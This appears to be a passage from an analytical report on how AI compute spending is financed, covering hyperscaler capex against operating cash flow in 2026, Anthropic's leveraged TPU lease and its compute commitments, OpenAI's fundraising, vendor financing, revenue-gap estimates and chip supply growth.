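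Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) offers cleaner evidence that cash flow can affect investment. When the oil price collapsed in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses. By analogy, a slump in advertising could reduce Alphabet's or Meta's spending on AI even if demand for AI held up.

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the five hyperscalers' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would pass operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI described this as an extrapolation rather than a forecast, and noted that starting the cash flow trend earlier could move the date by a quarter either way.

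Capex overtook operating cash flow at the predicted time, for the first time in data going back to 2011. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and brought in $542.9 billion of operating cash flow.

The five companies seem to have moved from a combined surplus to a shortfall in or very near the third quarter. 中财网's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流 但AI订单2.5万亿锁定长期增长* (2026) gives a combined shortfall of $44.7 billion that quarter for three companies, almost certainly Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion and Oracle a shortfall of $5.4 billion, so the five had a combined shortfall of about $31 billion. They therefore had a surplus of about $17 billion in the first half of the year.

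Epoch AI's trends did less well beneath the total. Ehsan's figures imply that operating cash flow grew 29% from the first nine months of 2025 and that capex doubled, so both grew faster than their trends. The dates for individual companies were also too late in two cases:

| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trends | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Capex still above cash flow |
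| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Crossed; a $42.4 billion shortfall over the last twelve months |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | Crossed in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Crossed in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Not yet crossed |

Alphabet's capex exceeded its operating cash flow early partly because of timing. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that swings in items such as inventory, unpaid bills and taxes lowered its cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with a year earlier. Without them, cash from operations would have covered capex in the third quarter. Some of the inventory was probably for Google's own AI chips, which it now sells as complete systems.

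Capex growth sped up as the cash surplus shrank, which suggests that cash was not limiting spending. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% in the third quarter while its capex rose 114%, the fastest growth in five quarters.

Shareholders and lenders funded most of the increase in capex. Over nine months, the five companies' capex rose by about $278 billion, of which growth in operating cash flow covered about $121 billion. An 83% cut in share buybacks freed another $68 billion. The remaining $90 billion or so came from savings, borrowing and sales of new shares. In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* describes some of the companies raising money well before the point when capex exceeds operating cash flow.

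This supports Kaplan and Zingales for the four strongest companies, which could raise money easily and did not base their spending on cash flow. Microsoft had the most cash to spare but the slowest capex growth of the five when leases are included.

Oracle looks more like the financially constrained companies that Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen described. It has $125 billion of debt and a weaker credit rating than its rivals. In its latest quarter, it booked more than $30 billion of new AI contracts that require no Oracle capital, because customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware. It plans $90 billion to $95 billion of capex for its financial year and expects to supply no more than $70 billion of that in cash itself. So far, Oracle's tight finances have shifted some of the spending on chips to customers without stopping the chips from being built.

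### Spending plans as a predictor

The accelerator model fits the 2026 results best, provided it uses expected cloud sales and allows for the time companies need to catch up. Cash flow and share prices explain little of the latest growth, although either could matter more once companies need to raise money every quarter. A forecaster can predict next year's capex from the companies' own plans, without using any of these theories.

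Fitzgerald has collected the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft for 2026:

| Plan as of | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | at least $140 billion (estimate) | at least $640 billion |
| July | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion | $720–745 billion |
| October | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion | $720–740 billion |

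If the companies meet their October plans, the January total will have been about 12% too low. Wall Street analysts were further off in January, when their consensus for the year's AI capex was roughly $485 billion; by July it had risen to $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026). A forecast based on revenue growth alone would also have been too low. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites estimates that technology companies' infrastructure spending will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Raising the 2025 figure by the five hyperscalers' 19% revenue growth gives only $481 billion.

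Spending plans can also be too high for reasons unrelated to sales. Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity it had planned to use, and its cash capex in the quarter was 14% below analysts' expectations. A forecaster who saw only the spending figures might have mistaken the delay for weaker demand.

Capital spending is expected to rise again in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion. The analysts Gerut cites expect $1.2 trillion across the sector, 52% more than in 2026. Growth would slow from 96% this year, but spending would still rise by $410 billion. Alphabet has already signed purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its planned capex for 2026, though they cover energy and inventory as well as equipment. Commitments this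 large make spending less sensitive to a brief dip in sales than it would be under the full-adjustment accelerator.

### The telecom boom

The last time companies built networks ahead of an expected surge in digital demand was between 1996 and 2002. Telephone companies and new entrants laid fiber-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans, largely because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks, promoted the figure, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998).

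Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.6-fold a year. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko checked this rate against measurements. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the public first came online in large numbers. From 1997, growth slowed to roughly a doubling each year.

At the claimed rate, traffic would have grown about 25,000-fold from the end of 1996 to the end of 2000. Odlyzko's later estimates of traffic on US networks imply growth of between 13-fold and 23-fold. The industry had mistaken two exceptional years for a trend, and few outsiders could see the data that would have revealed the mistake.

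Revenue was an earlier and more accurate sign of trouble. US telecom companies' revenue grew roughly 8% a year, from about $210 billion in 1996 to about $290 billion in 2000, while their annual capex about doubled to more than $100 billion. Revenue then grew only about 3% in 2001 and fell slightly in 2002. Capex fell by about half within three years of its peak. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July, a month after it disclosed a large accounting fraud.

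The telecom bust was close to the accelerator's pattern, since investment collapsed when revenue had only stopped growing. Falling share prices and frightened lenders made the collapse worse, especially for new entrants that had never generated enough cash to pay for their networks. Tobin's q and cash flow explain little of the hyperscalers' boom, but they explain more of the telecom bust.

Internet traffic kept roughly doubling every year through the telecom bust. Network companies had so much spare capacity that prices fell about as fast as usage rose, so the extra traffic brought in no extra revenue. A forecast based only on usage would have missed the fall in capital spending. Forecasts for AI could fail in the same way if the number of tokens processed keeps soaring while the price per token collapses.

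The large cloud companies have better evidence of demand than the telecom builders had. Estimates in the early 2000s put the share of long-distance fiber in use below 5%, partly because new optical equipment had greatly raised the capacity of each strand. Oracle reports that customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips in its latest quarter. It also renewed or resold every expiring chip contract at 20% above the original price, although most of those chips were at least four years old. But these figures reflect a shortage, which can end within a year or two if every company orders more chips at the same time.

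The fiber remained in the ground after its owners failed, and later companies used it at low cost for video and cloud computing. The assets left by an AI bust would be less durable. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years. The other 35% went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If capital spending halved, existing computing power would remain available for some years, but its owners would have to keep buying chips just to prevent it from shrinking.

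## Paying for compute before the revenue arrives

OpenAI and Anthropic have no search engine or online store to pay for chips while AI sales catch up. If they want more compute than their customers have paid for, the money has to come from investors, lenders or suppliers. A developer's budget in any year is:

compute spending = revenue − other costs + outside money + savings spent

With enough outside money from share sales and loans, a developer can increase its compute for a while without revenue. It can also lease chips that another company borrows money to buy, as Anthropic did in 2026.

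### A gigawatt of chips on a five-year lease

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged.

The largest piece is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. The deal works like this:

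1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for this one deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money from investors led by funds that Apollo manages.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the chips in ready-built racks, owns them and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the loans don't run far ahead of the hardware that secures them.
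4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a supplier that profits when more TPUs go into service, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers what the lenders are still missing on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

The debt has three layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Place in line for repayment |
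|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | Ahead of B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Ahead of B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If Anthropic defaulted with all the debt outstanding and the racks sold for $12 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that money and Broadcom would pay them the other $18 billion they were owed. The B lenders would lose everything. They charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders because they have no guarantee and are repaid last, so Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that difference.

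Anthropic also needs buildings for the chips. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or about $10.6 million of debt per megawatt. Fluidstack, a data center operator, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google received rights to shares in the developer, TeraWulf, in return for this support. Lenders there still charge 7.75%, more than the A2 lenders do for the chips. Epoch AI suspects they worry about construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

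### What the lenders are relying on

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' compute. The timing of the loans is the best argument for this. If Anthropic's lease payments repay the whole $34.5 billion in equal yearly amounts at an average interest rate of about 6%, they come to about $8.2 billion a year. That would have been 91% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but 12% by the third quarter of 2026.

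The lenders were relying on revenue that Anthropic did not have yet, and it arrived within months. This is a single case in which the revenue came quickly, so it is weak evidence about how lenders would treat a company with slower sales.

They also took little of the risk themselves. In *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, the venture capitalist David Cahn wrote in the autumn of 2025 that debt investors would not bet directly on demand for data centers and wanted a creditworthy company behind each loan. The $4.5 billion of B debt shows this has changed somewhat since then, but it is only 13% of the total. In sponsored content in The Information, executives of three companies that rent out AI chips gave a similar account. One said capital markets will always finance contracts with investment-grade customers. Another, from Nebius, said its deal with Meta lets it borrow on Meta's credit,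 because Meta has agreed to buy any capacity Nebius can't sell.

The scale of this financing then depends on how much debt the suppliers can guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. If each gigawatt needed about $30 billion of guaranteed debt, Broadcom or other suppliers would have to guarantee roughly $600 billion. Epoch AI expects that if the first deals perform well, more lenders will become comfortable with them, and later deals can be larger and cheaper to finance. That is plausible, but a slump in AI sales would hurt both Anthropic's ability to pay and Broadcom's own business, just when lenders needed the guarantee.

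AI XPV Platform owns the racks, so if Anthropic defaulted, another user could take them over and they would keep running. In a forecast of the world's compute, a default would therefore reduce orders for new chips far more than the existing stock.

### Bills that stay when customers leave

Long contracts also prevent a developer from cutting compute when sales disappoint. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), citing the November amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

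A forecaster can treat these figures as an approximate minimum for Anthropic's compute spending without knowing future sales, because Anthropic can't easily buy less than it has committed to, though it can always buy more. The $70.7 billion is 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the obligations average another $117 billion a year.

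Some of Anthropic's compute commitments are less binding than they look. Its payments to SpaceX would total about $45 billion by May 2029, but Willison (2026) quotes a line in SpaceX's prospectus that lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment is closer to $4 billion. The agreements with the three large clouds are more binding. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver that capacity, so a late data center delays both the compute and the payments.

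Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, roughly 15% of what it must pay in the year from October. It has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year minimums, which would narrow the gap.

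Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic tries to limit this danger by planning its compute purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects sales to exceed about nine times in ten. If the company still follows that rule, its commitments reflect a cautious forecast of its revenue. Costs other than compute were about 45% of revenue in the third quarter. At that share, spending $117 billion a year on compute would require about $213 billion in annual sales to break even, roughly three times the third quarter's annual rate.

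### OpenAI's larger promises

OpenAI has larger reported commitments and smaller sales. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI has signed about $750 billion of compute commitments that run to the end of the decade. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company told investors in February to expect about $600 billion of compute spending and raised the figure by 43% five months later. OpenAI also lowered its projected cash burn to $278 billion at that time, so it must have been counting on more revenue, but its sales stalled in the autumn.

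Suppose the $750 billion comes due over the four years from 2027 to 2030. To roughly match it, OpenAI would need sales of about $80 billion in 2027, 60% above today's annualized $50 billion, and 60% growth in each year after that. This would leave nothing for staff or other costs. That 60% growth rate is well below OpenAI's growth rate since 2023, but far above its rate in October and November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
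|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $50 billion (November 2026) |
| Reported commitments through 2030 | $452 billion | about $750 billion |
| Commitments ÷ annualized revenue | 6.7 | 15 |
| Share sales in the autumn of 2026 | $81 billion | about $11 billion of a planned $20 billion |
| If revenue stayed flat, money would last until | spring 2028 | autumn 2028 |

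The last row gives a rough estimate of how long outside money could sustain compute spending if sales did not grow. For Anthropic, it counts only the proceeds of the share sale and keeps other costs at 45% of revenue. For OpenAI, it starts from the $130 billion of cash the company held at the end of September and keeps other costs at their 2025 level of about $18 billion. It also assumes that OpenAI's compute payments rise 60% a year from $50 billion in 2026, for a total of $750 billion over the following four years. Both companies could extend this time by raising more money or renegotiating, but a rise in their other costs would shorten it. Even so, a slump in sales that began now might not force either company to cut its compute for well over a year.

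Investors could shorten that period by refusing to provide more money, and in late 2026 they became more selective. Epoch AI published its reassuring analysis in August. By September, The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI’s Price Tag* described a growing split between technology companies and Wall Street in their financial views, and stock market worries had delayed several medium-sized share listings.

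OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (AiSeek, *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion*, 2026). In September, it set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It first lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, then cut the target to about $20 billion at the end of October because some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). Demand stayed weak, and OpenAI extended the deadline. An adviser to wealthy individuals told the Financial Times that none of his clients wanted to take part, the first time that had happened to him with an AI developer (金融界, *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模*, 2026). By early December, OpenAI had found about $11 billion and had postponed its stock market listing to 2027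 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, 2026).

This does not prove that OpenAI has run out of willing investors, because the company was asking for a valuation 47% higher than in March and might raise the full amount at a lower one. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) likewise describes backers whose concern is the valuation.

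Anthropic sold shares to the public in the same weeks. In mid-November, it planned to sell 825 million shares for at most $78 each, or $64 billion in total. It sold $81 billion worth, the largest initial public offering on record. Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, since Anthropic had said in its first prospectus that they would sell shares too. But the proceeds could have covered every compute bill due in the following year.

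Both companies faced the same nervous investors, who gave far more money to the one with faster-growing revenue and smaller losses. Outside money lets a company buy more compute than this year's revenue could pay for, but how much it can raise seems to depend on how fast its revenue has been growing. If that pattern holds, a slowdown in sales would reduce compute in later quarters, through canceled funding rounds and smaller contracts.

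### When chip sellers pay their customers

Some of the outside money comes from the companies that sell the chips. Cahn lists four arrangements from 2025. Nvidia said it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI for each gigawatt of new data centers, up to 10 gigawatts. AMD offered OpenAI the right to acquire up to 10% of AMD's shares as part of a 6-gigawatt deal. Broadcom announced a 10-gigawatt deal with OpenAI. Nvidia also agreed to buy computing capacity that its customer CoreWeave, a cloud company, could not sell to others.

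Cahn calls these deals vendor financing, in which a supplier helps its customer pay. The effect resembles a discount. If Nvidia sells $20 billion of chips and invests $10 billion in the buyer, the buyer needs only $10 billion from elsewhere, but Nvidia still reports $20 billion of revenue. Unlike a discount, the investment gives Nvidia shares that may gain or lose value.

In a hypothetical case, a chip seller invests in a developer whose own sales never grow. The developer spends all its money on the seller's chips, and chip prices don't change.

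| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's sales to outside customers | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Seller's investment in the developer | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $0 |
| Seller's revenue from chips | $15 billion | $25 billion | $45 billion | $5 billion |
| Seller's revenue minus its investment | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

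From the first year to the third, the seller's revenue and the compute it delivers each year both triple, but none of the growth comes from outside demand. When the investment stops, chip sales fall by 89%. Paul Krugman called circular flows of money like this a warning sign, in a passage that Asia Times reprinted.

The chips in this example are real, so a forecaster who estimated compute from the seller's revenue would be right in every year. But the forecaster would be wrong to treat that revenue as evidence that the growth could continue. The developer's revenue is the better warning sign, because it stays at $5 billion throughout.

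The real deals are less circular than the invented one. Cahn puts the cost of a gigawatt at $40 billion or more, about half of it for chips. Nvidia's $10 billion would cover at most a quarter of that. Nvidia would get its money back through about $20 billion of chip sales, but others would have to supply the remaining $30 billion or more. Cahn also thought the deals were closer to statements of intent than firm commitments.

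In 2025, Cahn argued that the supply chain was paying for its own expansion because end customers were not. That description no longer fits Anthropic, whose customers paid 1.7 times its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. It better fits OpenAI, whose 2026 revenue will probably cover only about three-quarters of its compute spending.

The sums are still growing. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) describes a group of large Wall Street firms that wants to finance AI infrastructure. The idea came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said AI developers and start-ups would have access to the money. The article warns that disappointing AI revenue could hurt chip sellers, developers, cloud providers and lenders at the same time, because each now depends on the others' payments.

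### Cahn's gap between spending and revenue

How much revenue would justify all this spending? Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*, proposed a simple calculation in September 2023:

revenue required = Nvidia's yearly data center sales × 2 × 2

The first doubling covers the rest of a data center's costs, such as energy and buildings. The second allows a 50% margin for the company that sells the final AI product. Nvidia's sales were heading for $50 billion a year, so each year's chips would need to generate $200 billion in revenue over their lifetime. Cahn then assumed, generously, that ten large technology companies would soon earn $5 billion or $10 billion each from AI, when OpenAI's revenue was about $1 billion. That still left $125 billion of the $200 billion uncovered.

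In June 2024, Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* raised the requirement to $600 billion and the gap to $500 billion. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised the requirement to $1.5 trillion in July 2026. Cahn gets the same figure by doubling the roughly $750 billion that hyperscalers were expected to spend on data centers that year.

| | Nvidia sales implied by the formula | Revenue required | Annualized revenue of the leading developers | Required ÷ actual |
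|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion | $1 billion (OpenAI) | 200 |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion | $3.4 billion (OpenAI) | 176 |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion | about $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 14 |

The gap has grown about tenfold in dollars since 2023. But the ratio of the requirement to developers' revenue has fallen by more than 90%, because revenue grew about 100-fold while the requirement grew 7.5-fold.

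Updating the dollar gap requires a broader count of AI revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $118 billion in the autumn. Lightsource's *berkeley agentic ai summit 2026 takeaways* gives $37 billion for Microsoft's AI business and more than $25 billion for Amazon's. The total is about $180 billion, though some money is counted twice because AI developers pay Microsoft and Amazon for cloud services. Subtracting this total from $1.5 trillion leaves a gap of about $1.3 trillion.

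That subtraction exaggerates the problem because it compares the $1.5 trillion the chips must earn over their whole life with the $180 billion AI earns in one year. A fairer test spreads the required revenue over the equipment's life. Cahn estimates that everything built since late 2022 needs to earn about $3 trillion. If the equipment lasts six years, it has to earn $500 billion a year, about three to four times current revenue. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by that multiple in less than eight months of 2026. If the equipment lasts only four years, it has to earn $750 billion a year. In 2024, Cahn expected chips to have short lives because each new generation makes the last one less valuable, but the recent shortage has kept old chips in demand.

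Assuming a 30% margin instead of 50% lowers the July requirement from $1.5 trillion to $1.07 trillion. But Cahn thinks the formula increasingly understates the need, because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips and the rising price of memory.

Analysts also disagree on what counts as AI revenue. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares estimates from $307 billion at the research firm IDC to $1.478 trillion at its rival Gartner. Gartner's total would nearly close the gap, but it includes the full price of every device with an AI feature and $268 billion of AI servers, which are part of the spending that revenue is supposed to repay. Another investor, Guido Appenzeller, objected in 2023 that AI would become part of all software, so companies could spread the cost of $50 billion of chips over $5 trillion of yearly spending on information technology (summarized in Ben's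 Bites' *a16z investor*). Those companies might pay for the chips, but his argument doesn't show that they will spend more than they already do.

The gap has so far failed to predict when spending would stop. Cahn wrote in 2023 that companies were building too much chip capacity, and by his own formula Nvidia's sales then rose 7.5-fold. The gap measures how much faith investors need, and that faith can last for years. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) argues that it is now running out, even though he sees AI improving faster than ever. He adds that software companies survived the 2022 downturn by cutting staff, but most young AI companies have few staff and spend almost everything on chips. If investors withdraw, these companies will mainly have to cut compute.

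### Heninger's limit on capital

Heninger took a different route in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. Instead of asking what revenue would justify the spending, he asked how long investors could keep supplying it. In September 2025, OpenAI had received about $62 billion of capital in total, Anthropic $30 billion and Elon Musk's xAI $22 billion. The totals were growing 2.2×, 3.5× and 3.3× a year. He extended the trends, "recklessly" in his own word:

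| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | All three | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | $280 billion | $270 billion | $230 billion | $780 billion | US venture capital funds: $1.2 trillion |
| July 2030 | $3 trillion | $12 trillion | $8 trillion | $23 trillion | Sovereign wealth funds: $14.3 trillion |
| July 2033 | $34 trillion | $520 trillion | $310 trillion | $864 trillion | All the world's wealth: about $500 trillion |

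The trends can't last until 2033. The size of the pool matters little because the three companies' combined total grows about 3.1× a year between 2027 and 2030. A pool ten times as large would last only two years longer.

Heninger's trends were too low over the first 15 months. They imply that by early December 2026 OpenAI would have raised a total of about $177 billion and Anthropic about $130 billion. The March round and the $11 billion from the autumn bring OpenAI's actual total to about $195 billion. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May and its public share sale bring its total to at least $176 billion.

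But Heninger's main assumption has not held. He supposed that developers spend most of the capital they raise instead of saving it, so a slowdown in fundraising would soon slow AI development. OpenAI's $130 billion of cash equals about two-thirds of all the capital it has raised. Anthropic's lenders have also paid for chips and buildings that other companies own, and that debt isn't included in Anthropic's total. Capital raised therefore overstated OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 and understated Anthropic's.

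Heninger also wrote that the growth in capital would have to end soon unless developers earned more than they were projecting. Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was $35.3 billion, already above its most optimistic projection for 2027, which was $34.5 billion.

To stay on Heninger's trend until July 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise about another $180 billion in seven months. OpenAI might be unable to raise its share, while Anthropic might not need to because its customers already pay for most of its growth. In that case, a fall in Anthropic's fundraising would be weak evidence about its compute.

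## Chip supply and the world total

A developer with enough money can keep adding computing power by taking over existing chips, as Anthropic did when it rented SpaceX's data centers. But the world total grows only as fast as factories make chips and builders connect them to power.

### Growing by taking a larger share

A developer's compute equals its share of the world's compute times the world total, so:

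growth in a developer's compute = growth in the world's compute × growth in the developer's share

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's total roughly tripled, so OpenAI's share of the total rose by about half. Anthropic's computing power grew 5.7-fold, which implies that its share nearly doubled.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the uncertainty comes from the world total. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some had not yet been installed. About 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or about 12 million if it took two. The two companies' combined 2.9 million H100-equivalents would be 18% of 16 million or 24% of 12 million.

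To show how long a developer's compute can grow faster than the world's, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about 2.5 years and passing 80% within five. In the table, the world starts with 100 units of compute and no chips are retired.

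| | World compute | The two developers' compute | Their share of the total | Their share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| Year 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| Year 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| Year 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| Year 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| Year 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

The last column shows the tighter limit. By the fifth year, OpenAI and Anthropic would need nearly every new chip in the world, and in the sixth they would need more than factories make. They would run short well before that, because other users won't give up all their chips. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it to choose what people see in their feeds and search results. If Google and Meta kept that third, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach the limit in a little over four years.

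The date depends heavily on the growth rates. If the world's compute grows 2.5× a year instead of 3×, the two developers would reach 100% of it in 3.4 years rather than 5.6. Other leading developers are also competing for the same chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division add up to about 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, together they would reach 100% in 3.4 years.

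Once the leading developers can't raise their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. To sustain 4× growth, the whole industry would then have to buy four times as much compute each year. With compute per dollar improving 45% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year. If AI capital spending is $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch AI suggests it might be, it would have to reach about $21 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

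Revenue would still matter after that point, but mostly for deciding who gets the chips. A developer whose sales grew faster than its rivals' could outbid them and keep expanding for a while. But the computing power implied by all the developers' revenue forecasts would add up to more than factories could supply.

### How fast the world total is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. In an earlier release of Epoch AI's data, Nvidia and Google chips sold in the last quarter of 2022 had the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, and those sold in the same quarter a year later had the computing power of about 530,000.

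Google's chips alone now far exceed that. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Worldwide chip sales were equivalent to about 4 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then followed the 2.5× trend, they reached about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026, and TPUs made up about 25% of them.

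Part of the apparent slowdown since 2023 comes from the data starting in different years for different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has figures from 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for every other company. The 3.8-fold growth in total compute sold from 2023 to 2024 is therefore probably too high, because other companies' 2023 chips weren't counted. Nvidia and Google together sold about 3.1 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2023. Total compute sold also grew about 3.1-fold in 2025, so growth may have been steadier across those two years than the totals suggest. The sixfold growth during 2023 isn't affected, since it comes from Nvidia and Google.

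The estimates are also imprecise. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual chips run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it. An error that stays the same percentage every quarter doesn't affect the growth rate, but one that changes with each new chip generation does.

Growth in the stock of all chips sold has slowed toward the growth rate of new sales, as expected for a cumulative total. The stock grew about 3.3× a year from 2022 to late 2025, according to Epoch AI, but only 2.6× in the most recent year. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute in 2026 while the world's grew 2.6×, their combined share would rise from 18% to about 28%.

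### Nvidia's revenue as a guide

Nvidia designs the chips that provide well over half of the world's AI computing power, and it reports its sales every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the revenue of Nvidia's data center division and the part that comes from chips and servers, excluding networking equipment. Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so the table labels each one by the calendar year it mostly covers.

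| | Data center revenue | Chips and servers only | Computing power sold, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | about 0.27 million |
| 2023 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | about 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | about 3.3 million |
| Growth, 2023 to 2024 | 2.4× | 2.6× | 3.0× |

Nvidia's sales have kept climbing since then. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. About 93% came from data centers, so the data center division sold nearly as much in those three months as in all of 2024.

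Nvidia's revenue has two advantages over a developer's as a guide to the world's compute. It covers sales to nearly every kind of buyer, so it doesn't change when Anthropic outbids another company for a data center. It also comes from selling the hardware itself, so it can triple only if Nvidia sells more chips, better chips or the same chips at higher prices. A developer, however, can triple its revenue by raising its margins or moving chips from research to serving customers.

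Nvidia's sales growth needs an adjustment before it can predict growth in computing power. Spending on AI chips across the industry grew only 1.6-fold in 2025, while the computing power sold grew 3.1-fold. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 4.3-fold that year, which was closer to the growth in computing power than chip spending was.

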